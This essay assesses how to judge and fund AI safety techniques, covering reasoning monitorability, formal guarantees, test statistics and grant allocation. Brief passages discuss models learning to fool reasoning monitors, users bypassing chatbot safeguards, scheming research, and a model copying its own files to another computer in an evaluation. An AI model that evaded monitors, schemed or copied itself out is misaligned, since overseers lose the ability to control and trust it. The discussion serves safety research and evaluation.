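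Developers may be able to slow the decline in monitorability. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. It uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to fool one. They tried the stage on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it, and it helped in all three. It is unclear whether this would work on the largest models. Even reasoning that predicts an answer well can leave out the model's motive for giving it.

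Someone who backed the technique in 2022 made a good bet, but its value in 2024 or 2025 is a poor guide to its value now. An estimate of promise should therefore be dated and state the conditions it depends on. For this technique, the main condition is that models still need to write down the reasoning that matters. A funder can ask for this to be measured in each new generation of models. If they no longer do, the funder can move money from better monitors to training methods like Bakker and Anwar's, or to other kinds of oversight.

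### The ideas nobody remembers

People know about the perceptron controversy because neural networks eventually succeeded. If they had failed, the decisions to drop them in the 1960s would now look like good judgement, or more likely nobody would discuss them. Researchers have also rightly dropped an unknown number of other ideas, so drawing lessons only from the neglected ideas that later succeeded is survivorship bias.

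It leads people to confuse two proportions. Suppose that researchers propose 1,000 ideas and 20 eventually succeed.

| Early results | Succeed | Fail | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 15 | 900 | 1.6% |
| Strong | 5 | 80 | 5.9% |

Three quarters of the successes began with weak results, so a historian of famous breakthroughs could truthfully report that most of them looked bad at first. Yet ideas with strong early results were more than three times as likely to succeed as ideas with weak ones. A funder needs the success rates in the last column, which can't be worked out from the successes alone.

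The invented numbers illustrate the mistake, but nobody knows the real ones for AI safety. To estimate them, a researcher could start from a list compiled before the outcomes were known, such as every safety technique presented at certain conferences between 2018 and 2020. Funders could add the proposals they rejected. The researcher would draw 100 at random and define success in advance, perhaps as outsiders confirming the main claim within eight years. One group of assessors would see only each technique's first-year results, without names, and rate them as weak or strong. A separate group would find out which techniques later succeeded.

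The follow-up of 101 medical findings and the retest of nine image defences both started from a complete list in much this way, so their cases weren't chosen for being memorable.

A sample like this would still leave some doubt. If none of the 100 techniques succeeded, the true success rate could easily be as high as 3%. Assessors would also recognise some famous papers even with the names removed. The length of the follow-up matters too. Neural networks would have counted as a failure in 1980, and so would general relativity if the follow-up had ended during the decades when it attracted little research.

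A harder problem is that abandoned ideas get no further tests. In the records, a technique that failed because it was bad looks the same as one that failed because people stopped working on it. A researcher could partly separate the two by choosing ten abandoned techniques at random and paying people to try each again for a month with current models. If two or three now worked, funders would have reason to think the field gives up too early. If none did, that would be mild evidence that the field had mostly been right to move on.

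## What a safety guarantee says and how to spot an overclaimed one

A test covers only the cases someone tried, so image defences could pass their designers' tests and still fail when outsiders attacked them. If its assumptions hold, a guarantee covers every case in a stated range, tried or not. A technique with a guarantee therefore looks more promising than one with a good test score. How much more promising depends on what the guarantee covers, which is easy to overstate.

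### Five parts of a guarantee

Suppose a company sells a computer and announces a proof that nobody can log in without the right key. A full statement of the guarantee would name the property, the range of cases, the assumptions, the probability of error, and the link between the mathematical object and the real system. The table gives a possible example of each and shows what the company would overclaim by leaving it out.

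| Part | In the login proof | Overclaim without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The login program never opens a session without the right key | "The computer is secure", although an employee with a key can still steal data |
| Range of cases | Every message of up to 4,096 characters | "No message gets past it", although a longer one might |
| Assumptions | The processor carries out every instruction correctly | "Nobody can break in", although someone who disturbs the hardware might |
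| Probability of error | A random guess at the key works one time in a billion | "Guessing is impossible", although a billion guesses have a 63% chance of at least one success |
| Link to the real system | The program in the proof is the one on the computer | "This computer is safe", although an update has replaced the program |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that attackers have hacked some formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. The proofs may still have been correct, because they applied only to processors that behave as designed.

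### What randomised smoothing certifies

Randomised smoothing is a defence for image classifiers that comes with a theorem. It turns an ordinary classifier into a "smoothed" one:

1. A computer makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to each.
2. The ordinary classifier labels every copy.
3. The smoothed classifier answers with the most common label.

Other researchers had already proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest one possible without knowing more about the classifier. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p₂ the probability that it gets the runner-up. Then no alteration smaller than

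R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is a normal quantile, the point on a standard bell curve that a random value falls below with probability p. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1.

With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the quantiles are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by about five steps each.

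The proof covers the worst case. An attacker who alters the photograph shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. Among classifiers that give 90% of the original copies the same label, the share given that label falls most for one that divides the possible images with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. Even that classifier gives the original label to 74% of the copies after a shift of 0.32, and the share falls to half only at 0.64. The proof doesn't depend on how the ordinary classifier works, so it applies to large neural networks, which earlier proof methods could not handle.

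The theorem guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is right. If the ordinary classifier takes 90% of the noisy copies of a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the smoothed classifier will reliably make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues therefore reported certified accuracy, the share of test photographs that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies to a given radius. On 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, the best certified accuracy was 49% for a radius of 0.5, 37% for 1 and 12% for 3. With no attacker, the same classifiers were right on 67%, 57% and 44% of photographs, so the ones that withstood larger alterations made more mistakes on ordinary photographs.

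The range is also narrow, since a sticker on the sign or a tilted camera can easily change the pixels by more than 0.64 in total. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who mislabels some of the training data, which requires a separate theorem, such as the one in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020).

Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated, and the certificate has some probability of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues estimated p₁ from 100,000 noisy copies of each photograph, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. If 90,000 of those copies agree, the certified radius is 0.63, slightly below the ideal 0.64. With only 100 copies, of which 90 agree, the radius falls to about 0.38. A company that certified a million photographs this way could expect up to a thousand false certificates.

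The theorem also doesn't fully describe the real system. It assumes an ideal classifier that uses exact probabilities, but the program a company would run has to estimate them by sampling, and it returns no answer when no label is clearly ahead. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can stay just inside the certified radius and still make the program return no answer much of the time. A missing answer may be as bad as a wrong one when a car is approaching a stop sign.

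### What a clean test record shows

Most safety claims have no theorem behind them and rest on tests. Imagine that a chatbot gives no harmful answers in 1,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. At 95% confidence, the testers can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. For n clean tests the limit is

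1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 harmful answers in a million uses. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests with no harmful answers.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers wrote 20 questions and reworded each one 50 times, they may have little more than 20 independent tests, and the limit for 20 tests is about 14%. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so the limit doesn't apply to any language, topic or kind of user that the tests left out.

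Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. This conclusion is weaker than it may sound, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. They add that the conclusion could stop holding if other drivers became more aggressive around such cars. Chatbots face users who deliberately try to make them fail. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

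### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

To cover the cases that tests miss, Dalrymple and colleagues propose what they call guaranteed safe AI. An AI system's output would have to pass a mathematical check before it could affect anything. The check has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the output would affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
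- A verifier proves that the output meets the specification according to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is an AI system that designs DNA. Before a machine made a sequence, the verifier would show that the risk of harm was below a set limit, using a model of how molecules cause disease.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing at level 1 or 2 and strong guarantees starting at level 8. World models range from none at all, to a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, to models derived from the laws of physics. A funder can use these scales to ask an applicant about each component separately, which is useful because even a flawless proof about a simulator is no more reliable than the simulator.

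A footnote in the proposal makes this precise. If the world model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only 37% if ε is one in a thousand but 99.9% if ε is one in a million, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue by analogy with older industries. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and engineers later used deeper engineering theory to cut the rate to under 0.4% per decade. They also admit serious difficulties, especially in writing the specification. "Harm" is vague, and a measurable stand-in may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for the stand-in.

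### Can anyone build the world model?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that proofs can establish much about the physical world. He notes that when engineers model bridges, they get estimates rather than guarantees. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification, the mathematical proof of a program's properties, to show that bugs in the landing software would not make it fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

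DNA is harder still. Dickson argues that a computer would have to simulate a human body for years to predict precisely what a new virus will do to people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares the advances in biology this would require to a thousand years of progress.

A reader of Dickson's essay objected that he was attacking an impossible version of the proposal. The objection is partly fair, because Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a DNA synthesis machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This would require a list of sequences and a way to recognise them, without needing a simulated body. But they also proposed the broader version, and a machine that cannot make any pathogen on a list could still make a new one.

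Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied to the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model has to be sound, meaning that it contains nothing false, but does not have to be exact. For example, if equipment is safe up to 60 degrees, a model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 is precise enough.

A model can be sound by being vague. If it allows for any temperature, it is never wrong, but nobody can prove anything useful with it. The disagreement is therefore about whether people can build models that are both sound and precise enough to be useful. Engineers have built such models for some aircraft controllers. Modelling people looks much harder, and a commenter on Ammann's reply asked how anyone would do it for human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including a set of possible human behaviours in the model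 and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. But if the set includes everything that a persuasive AI system could talk someone into, very little useful output would pass the check.

Ammann's most practical suggestion is to prove less at a time. In one design, a powerful controller runs a machine only while a simple backup controller could still bring it back to safety. The verifier then only has to check a couple of steps ahead, which keeps n small in the formula above. A monitor also compares the world model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on her reply, called monitoring an excellent idea but pointless for anyone who believed there was a guarantee. That seems hasty, since a guarantee depends on assumptions and a monitor can check some of them.

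Part of the dispute comes from the name. Dickson thought supporters were promising a failure rate of 0%. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal asks for a known limit on the failure rate, not a rate of zero. The paper's definition says the same, but people who hear "guaranteed safe" will often understand it as Dickson did.

Dickson's last objection is that even if the proof is correct, a buyer has to know that the actual machine is the one the proof describes, without a hidden fault or back door. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no straightforward way to check. Ammann now lists this among the unsolved problems.

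### Long proofs and short specifications

When the debate began in 2024, proofs about software still took experts years. Steve Omohundro, who had written an earlier proposal for provably safe systems with the physicist Max Tegmark, wrote in a comment on Dickson's essay that he expected AI to match a PhD mathematician at proving theorems by 2026.

AI has since gone well past that. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities report in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that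 they certified it as correct the day after its release.

People can trust this proof without reading its 17 million lines if they trust the checker and confirm that the statement it checked is the one Riemann made. That statement is short, and mathematicians have long agreed on it. There is no short, agreed statement of "this chatbot never gives harmful advice", because whether advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying that would require a dependable way to read the model's beliefs, which researchers working on lie detectors are still looking for.

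Software is an easier case because many security properties can be defined exactly. One example is that a program never reads memory outside the area set aside for it. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover the compiled code that the computer runs, which removes one gap between the proof and the real system.

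So far this supports Dickson's view that AI would help with proving sooner than with modelling and specification. But he was too pessimistic in expecting major help against serious AI threats to arrive only with superintelligence, if at all. Proofs that remove bugs before AI systems can exploit them already help somewhat against cyberattacks.

### What became of ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple originally led. It began in 2024 with a plan to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind "gatekeepers", systems that check its outputs as the proposal describes.

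The plan has changed a good deal. ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning that the programme needed, after paying for up to five teams to write full proposals. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

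ARIA also dropped the next round of projects on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that AI had advanced faster than ARIA projected, "falsifying the hypothesis" that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A demonstration of a gatekeeper matters less if people can already get the same AI without one. In the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, its new director, Ammann, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA has moved the £18 million to tools for writing and checking proofs.

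The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is offering £20 million to teams that build important software components with computer-checked proofs, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and a proposal deadline of 31 October 2026. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and in each one an independent group attacks their software. A good precedent is an American military research programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system called seL4, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a helicopter with people aboard.

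In Lakatos's terms this is partly a retreat from physical systems to the area where specifications are easiest to write. It is sensible because the threat is urgent and the regular attacks provide a test that the early image defences lacked. ARIA cancelled its larger demonstrations before running them, so the original idea remains mostly untested. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to physical systems before the programme ends in late 2027. She also expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, and she is funding ways for people to audit them.

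### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

An asymptotic guarantee for a training method means that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough of things such as training time and data, but it need not specify how much is enough. If a method's failure rate after n training examples is at most 100 ÷ √n, a hundred million examples bring it down to 1%. If the limit is 1,000,000 ÷ √n, the same result takes 10¹⁶ examples, which no developer could collect. A theorem that shows only that the failure rate eventually declines applies to both methods.

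Resolution, which Irving helped to found, wants guarantees of this kind for methods such as debate. Its founders say that such guarantees exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that they will not try to prove any for neural networks. They aim to prove that a training method leads to aligned behaviour if the training process meets certain assumptions, and then to bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They expect the assumptions not to hold exactly, and say that experiments could increase confidence even in a formal proof.

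This plan is a reason to pursue the research, but not to rely on its results. A theorem about idealised training can show which methods would fail even under good conditions and which assumptions researchers most need to test. But researchers still have to judge whether the theorem applies to a real model, as they do with debate's theorems about perfect players.

### Questions to ask about a claim

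A reader who cannot follow a proof can still ask five questions about a claim of safety.

1. What can the attacker do? The threat model should say what an attacker or a misbehaving model can see and change, and how many attempts it gets. For randomised smoothing, the attacker may make any alteration smaller than R. If a claim mentions no attacker, it probably describes ordinary use.
2. Have people who wanted the method to fail tried to break it? It helps to know how long they had and whether they knew how the method worked.
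3. Would something simpler do as well? Sparse autoencoders looked impressive until researchers compared them with counting words. For a guarantee, the comparison might be with a system that refuses every request, since it never gives harmful advice either.
4. Does the safety score just track general ability? If so, it will rise with every new model, whatever the safety researchers do.
5. Does the headline match the theorem? The quickest check is to put the two side by side and look for the five parts of a guarantee in each. "Claude proved that 123 libraries are free of bugs" would be an overclaim, because a library can have every security property in the proof and still give wrong answers.

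The fourth question comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024), which compared scores on common safety benchmarks with general ability and training compute across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with ability. Say a company credits a new technique with raising its model's safety score from 60 to 70. If rival models of the same ability also score 70 without the technique, the company has a better model but no evidence that the technique helped. To test the technique, it would have to train the same model with and without it. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have a low correlation too.

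A young technique will often lack good answers to several of these questions. A funder can pay for the work needed to find them, but a company that wants to depend on the technique needs them now.

### Claiming too little, and claiming too much danger

People can also understate what AI systems or safety techniques can do. Samuel Bowman's *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) urges caution in reporting how language systems fail. A report of failure should state its range and assumptions, just as a guarantee should. In 2023, it was accurate to say that "debate between copies of GPT-4 did not help judges in this test", but it would have been an underclaim to say that debate between AI models does not help judges. A funder who believed the broader claim might have stopped paying for debate research a year before stronger models gave better results.

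By the same zero-failure calculation, if a model fails at a dangerous task in all 1,000 independent attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds less than about 0.3% of the time with those prompts and tools. This doesn't show that the model can't do the task, because someone with a better prompt may succeed on the first try. Testers who report that the model can't do it are therefore overclaiming its safety.

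Evidence of danger can be overclaimed as well. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and it urges researchers on scheming to avoid the same mistakes. Summerfield, Luettgau and their colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, so they have no obvious interest in playing down the risk.

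One well-documented anecdote is enough to refute the claim that a model never does something, but it doesn't show how often the model does it, or why. If a model copies its own files to another computer after researchers have told it to pursue a goal by any means, it may be following the instruction. The researchers could run the test a few hundred times with the instruction and a few hundred times without it, and report how often the model copied its files in each case.

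## How funders and reviewers divide money among unproven techniques

A funder who knew how promising every technique was would still have to decide how to divide the money among them. Giving it all to the technique most likely to succeed can be the wrong choice for a whole field, even when it would be right for a single team.

### Ten teams and two methods

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that any one chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays. So they all use X-rays and "are still working on the problem". Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few had built models.

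Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no available force could move a continent. But a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea. Kitcher thinks this was good for geology, even if du Toit's own choice was unreasonable given the evidence he had.

Suppose a field has ten teams and two methods. Method A succeeds with probability 0.6 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ) if n teams work on it, and Method B succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.5ᵐ) if m teams do. Adding teams raises the chance of success toward a limit of 60% for A and 30% for B, and each extra team closes half of the remaining gap.

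With all ten teams on A, the chance of success is 0.60. Moving three of them away costs A less than half a percentage point, because by then the method is crowded. Those three teams give B a chance of 0.26. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − 0.595) × (1 − 0.2625) ≈ 0.70.

The exact split hardly matters. Dividing the teams six and four gives 0.71, and five and five gives 0.70. Even if B could never do better than 1%, moving one team to it would still help very slightly.

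The result depends on crowding. If each extra team closed only a tenth of the gap, putting all ten teams on A would succeed 39% of the time, compared with 37% for putting seven on A and three on B. Kitcher also considered methods that yield little until enough people work on them. A field with enough people for only one such method should put everyone on one method.

Kitcher also asked whether scientists with "baser motives" might serve their community better than high-minded ones. In this example they would serve it rather well. Suppose the teams on a successful method share the credit equally. With all ten on A, each team can expect 0.06 of a success, while a team that moved to B alone could expect 0.15. Teams would keep moving until seven were on A and three on B, when no team would gain by switching. But teams also need salaries, and if every funder ranks the two methods and pays only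 for A, ambitious researchers will work on A like everyone else. Several independent funders can therefore repeat the chemists' mistake unless each knows what the others are paying for.

### Methods that fail for the same reason

The 0.70 is based on the assumption that B is as likely to work when A fails as when A succeeds. The table keeps each method's chance of success the same and changes only how the methods' outcomes are related.

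| Relation between the methods | All ten on A | Seven on A, three on B |
|---|---|---|
| They never both succeed | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| They succeed or fail independently | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Both need an assumption that is 75% likely to be true | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| B succeeds only in cases where A does too | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Kitcher kept the algebra simple by assuming that the two methods never both succeed, which is the case most favourable to dividing the teams. In the last row, dividing them does very slightly worse than leaving them all on A.

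Two probes that detect lying from a model's activations will both fail if the activations don't record whether the model is lying, however different the probes' designs. AI debate doesn't depend on that assumption, so a funder who already supports a probe team may gain more from adding a debate team than from adding another probe team with a somewhat better score. Nobody can measure precisely in advance how much projects depend on the same assumptions, but a funder can ask each applicant which assumption would make the project fail if it were false, and then check whether several applicants give the same answer.

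### Can researchers share their results too quickly?

A field may begin with its teams well divided between methods and then drop the better one because of bad luck. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this in 2007 and 2010. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes the simpler version with doctors who have an old drug that works 50% of the time and a new one that, unknown to them, works 50.1% of the time.

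1. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that the new drug is better.
2. She gives a batch of patients whichever drug she currently thinks is better.
3. She updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
4. The doctors repeat this until they all settle on one drug.

Doctors learn nothing about the new drug from using the old one, so if they all lose faith in the new drug, nobody collects any more data on it and the mistake is permanent. Bad luck is common with such a small difference. In a batch of 1,000 patients, the new drug has about a 46% chance of curing fewer than 500. When every doctor sees every result, an unlucky run can discourage them all at once. But if they are arranged in a ring and each hears only from her two neighbours, some keep using the new drug, and their later results can win the others back. Zollman found that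 closely connected groups agreed sooner but were more often wrong. In a 2010 paper, he got the same result with a more flexible model of belief, and also found that stubborn scientists could protect a group in much the same way as poor communication.

Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simpler model with a much wider range of values, at least 10,000 times for each setting, and compared the ring with a group in which everyone is in touch. The ring was more reliable only when there were few researchers, small batches and very little difference between the options. Otherwise it only slowed everyone down. One reason is that large batches are rarely misleading. If the new drug worked 55% of the time, fewer than 0.1% of batches of 1,000 would make it look worse than the old one.

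The best-known historical example is also weaker than it once seemed. Doctors long neglected the largely correct idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The usual explanation is that a large 1954 study by Palmer, a prominent specialist, found no bacteria in the stomach and convinced the whole profession. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (2021) analysed the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found signs that researchers had already abandoned the idea.

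Early safety research has few teams and small experiments, so it meets two of the three conditions. Nobody knows whether it meets the third, that the differences between techniques are small. Keeping results from colleagues would still be an odd remedy. The doctors in the model always use the drug they believe in, so they stay with the unpopular one only out of ignorance or stubbornness. A funder can instead publish every result and pay two teams to keep testing the unpopular technique, whatever those teams believe about it.

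That arrangement should be temporary. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that whatever keeps scientists working on different theories can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful one. The two teams could stop after an agreed number of tests, set high enough that bad luck would be unlikely to explain a poor result.

### Do reviewers mark down new ideas?

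An unproven technique will not get funded if reviewers reject unfamiliar proposals. Kevin Boudreau and others (2016) tested whether they do at an American medical school. They asked 142 researchers to each score 15 randomly assigned proposals from a set of 150. They counted a proposal as novel if it combined topics that earlier literature had not. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

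Lower scores would be fair if novel projects failed more often, but this experiment did not follow the projects to find out. Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan (2017) looked at what became of papers published in 2001. They counted a paper as novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Results varied more for novel papers, which tended to appear in less prestigious journals but were more likely to be among the most cited 1% in the long run. Their recognition came late, so a funder who checks citations after three years will undervalue them.

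However, Misha Teplitskiy and others (2022) studied submissions to 49 journals and found that the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than the least novel fifth. Perhaps novelty fares better in journals because a finished manuscript already shows whether the new idea worked, while reviewers of a proposal have to imagine it. If so, the bias against novelty is worst at the stage when safety funders make most of their decisions.

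This does not justify rewarding novelty for its own sake. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, criticise a well-known simulation that seemed to favour scientists who avoid what others have tried. They argue that deliberately seeking new approaches need not be the best way to search, and that the simulation gave no good reason for scientists to divide their labour. The example of the ten teams still holds, because B deserves three teams for being uncrowded and able to succeed where A fails, whether or not it is a new idea.

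### Lotteries and golden tickets

Some funders now use a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw decides among the rest. Reviewers can barely rank sound proposals, so the draw should lose little accuracy. It also stops a dislike of unfamiliar ideas from affecting the final choice.

The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unconventional ideas. In a survey of applicants published in 2020, 63% found the lottery acceptable for these grants and 25% did not. Support was higher among those who had won. Most said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, so it doesn't seem to have saved time as its advocates had hoped. The survey doesn't show whether the lottery picked better research than a panel would have.

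A lottery could help answer that question, though. Winners and losers of the same draw differ only by luck, so a safety funder that followed both groups for three years could see what its money had changed. But a draw reproduces whatever mix of ideas people submit. If nine out of ten sound proposals are for Method A, about nine out of ten grants will be too. A funder that wants three teams on Method B would have to hold a separate draw for it.

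Another remedy is to let a single reviewer approve a proposal. When scores are averaged, a proposal that scores 5, 5 and 1 gets 3.7 and loses to one that scores 4, 4 and 4, even though two of its three reviewers thought it outstanding. In the Villum Experiment programme, run by a Danish foundation, each reviewer has one "golden ticket" that secures funding for a proposal whatever the others think. The reviewers don't know who the applicants are, which makes it harder to use the ticket on a friend.

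There is little evidence yet on whether projects chosen with golden tickets do better than those chosen by panels. The idea suits areas where experts disagree, as they did about provable AI systems in the IAPS survey, because a ticket would let an expert who sees a way forward fund the attempt. It would not correct errors that all the reviewers share.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

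The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, is a large panel-based programme in AI safety. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and has since grown to £27 million. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

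Staff assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants worked with staff on their budgets, their plans and their "theory of change", an account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, a moderation board then considered them, and 60 won funding.

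About one application in eight passed the first round of review, and about six in ten of those passed the second. Any bias against unfamiliar ideas would therefore do most of its damage before applicants could explain their ideas at length. Making innovation a criterion should help somewhat, but a reviewer who distrusts a strange idea can still give it full marks for innovation and low marks for feasibility.

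All five criteria also apply to each project separately, so they don't cover whether several projects would fail for the same reason. The fund seems to have achieved some variety by drawing on many disciplines. One group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could constrain deployed AI systems. Two researchers at Stanford are testing an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome of training easier to predict. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. It is hard to think of a single false assumption that would make all three fail, though all of them could arrive too late.

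OpenAI contributed $7.5 million, about £5.6 million. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI argues that it has an advantage in work that needs its most advanced models and a lot of computing, but not in many other kinds of inquiry. It wants outsiders to do "uncorrelated" work that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working. This is Kitcher's argument, including the independence condition. OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection and paid for more of the projects that experts had already vetted. Individual projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million.

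### The $160 million grant to Resolution

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, made a much more concentrated bet, granting $160 million to one organisation, Irving's nonprofit Resolution. That is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire £27 million (about $36 million). Irving and others who founded Resolution came from the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project.

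Resolution's founders make a case for a single large organisation that resembles Kitcher's point about critical mass. They argue that if separate groups exchange ideas every six months and superintelligence arrives within a few years, the groups will have very few exchanges. They also expect partial successes in different areas to fill each other's gaps. For example, learning theory might show whether training can reach the safe outcomes that debate promises. AI companies may also refuse to share their newest models with groups too small to protect them. The money would still fund several approaches, because each research director would have considerable freedom over direction and hiring. The founders think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches.

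These bets may not be very independent. The directors all report to Irving, they share a preference for theory, and at first they depend on one funder. Resolution admits that experienced researchers are scarce and that it may be recruiting the people other new groups need. If so, part of the grant would move research from one group to another without adding to it. Resolution also does not plan to train beginners, who might have brought in different ideas.

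Resolution reports that Coefficient Giving confirmed its grant only six weeks after their first conversation. That is very fast for such a sum, although the founders' work had been public for years, so a funder would not have had to start from nothing. For people who expect superintelligence soon, a year of careful review would also have been a serious loss of time.

The grant provides $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on a combination of successful hiring and computing needs. This is a form of staged funding, in which a funder commits some money now and releases more if certain conditions are met. Like a pilot, staging lets a funder learn more before committing the rest. The conditions here, however, are not research milestones. Successful hiring shows that Resolution can use the money, but an organisation could employ 80 people and keep its computers busy without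 discovering anything that makes AI safer.

To see what a research condition might be worth, suppose there is a 30% chance (an invented figure) that the work looks fruitful after the first $108 million. A funder who released the remaining $52 million only in that case would save $36 million on average, about as much as the whole Alignment Project. A funder who released it whenever hiring went well would withhold it from work that looked unfruitful only if hiring had also gone badly.

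Funders have good reasons not to tie everything to results. Established researchers may not leave secure jobs for an organisation that could lose a third of its budget over one disappointing year, and theorists with a deadline may choose theorems they already know how to prove. A disappointing result is also hard to define. Resolution intends either to make progress on alignment or to find evidence of why alignment is hard, so almost any outcome could pass for success. Both results would be useful, but as with physicists' no-lose experiments, the evidence of difficulty is worth much only if somebody acts differently because of it.

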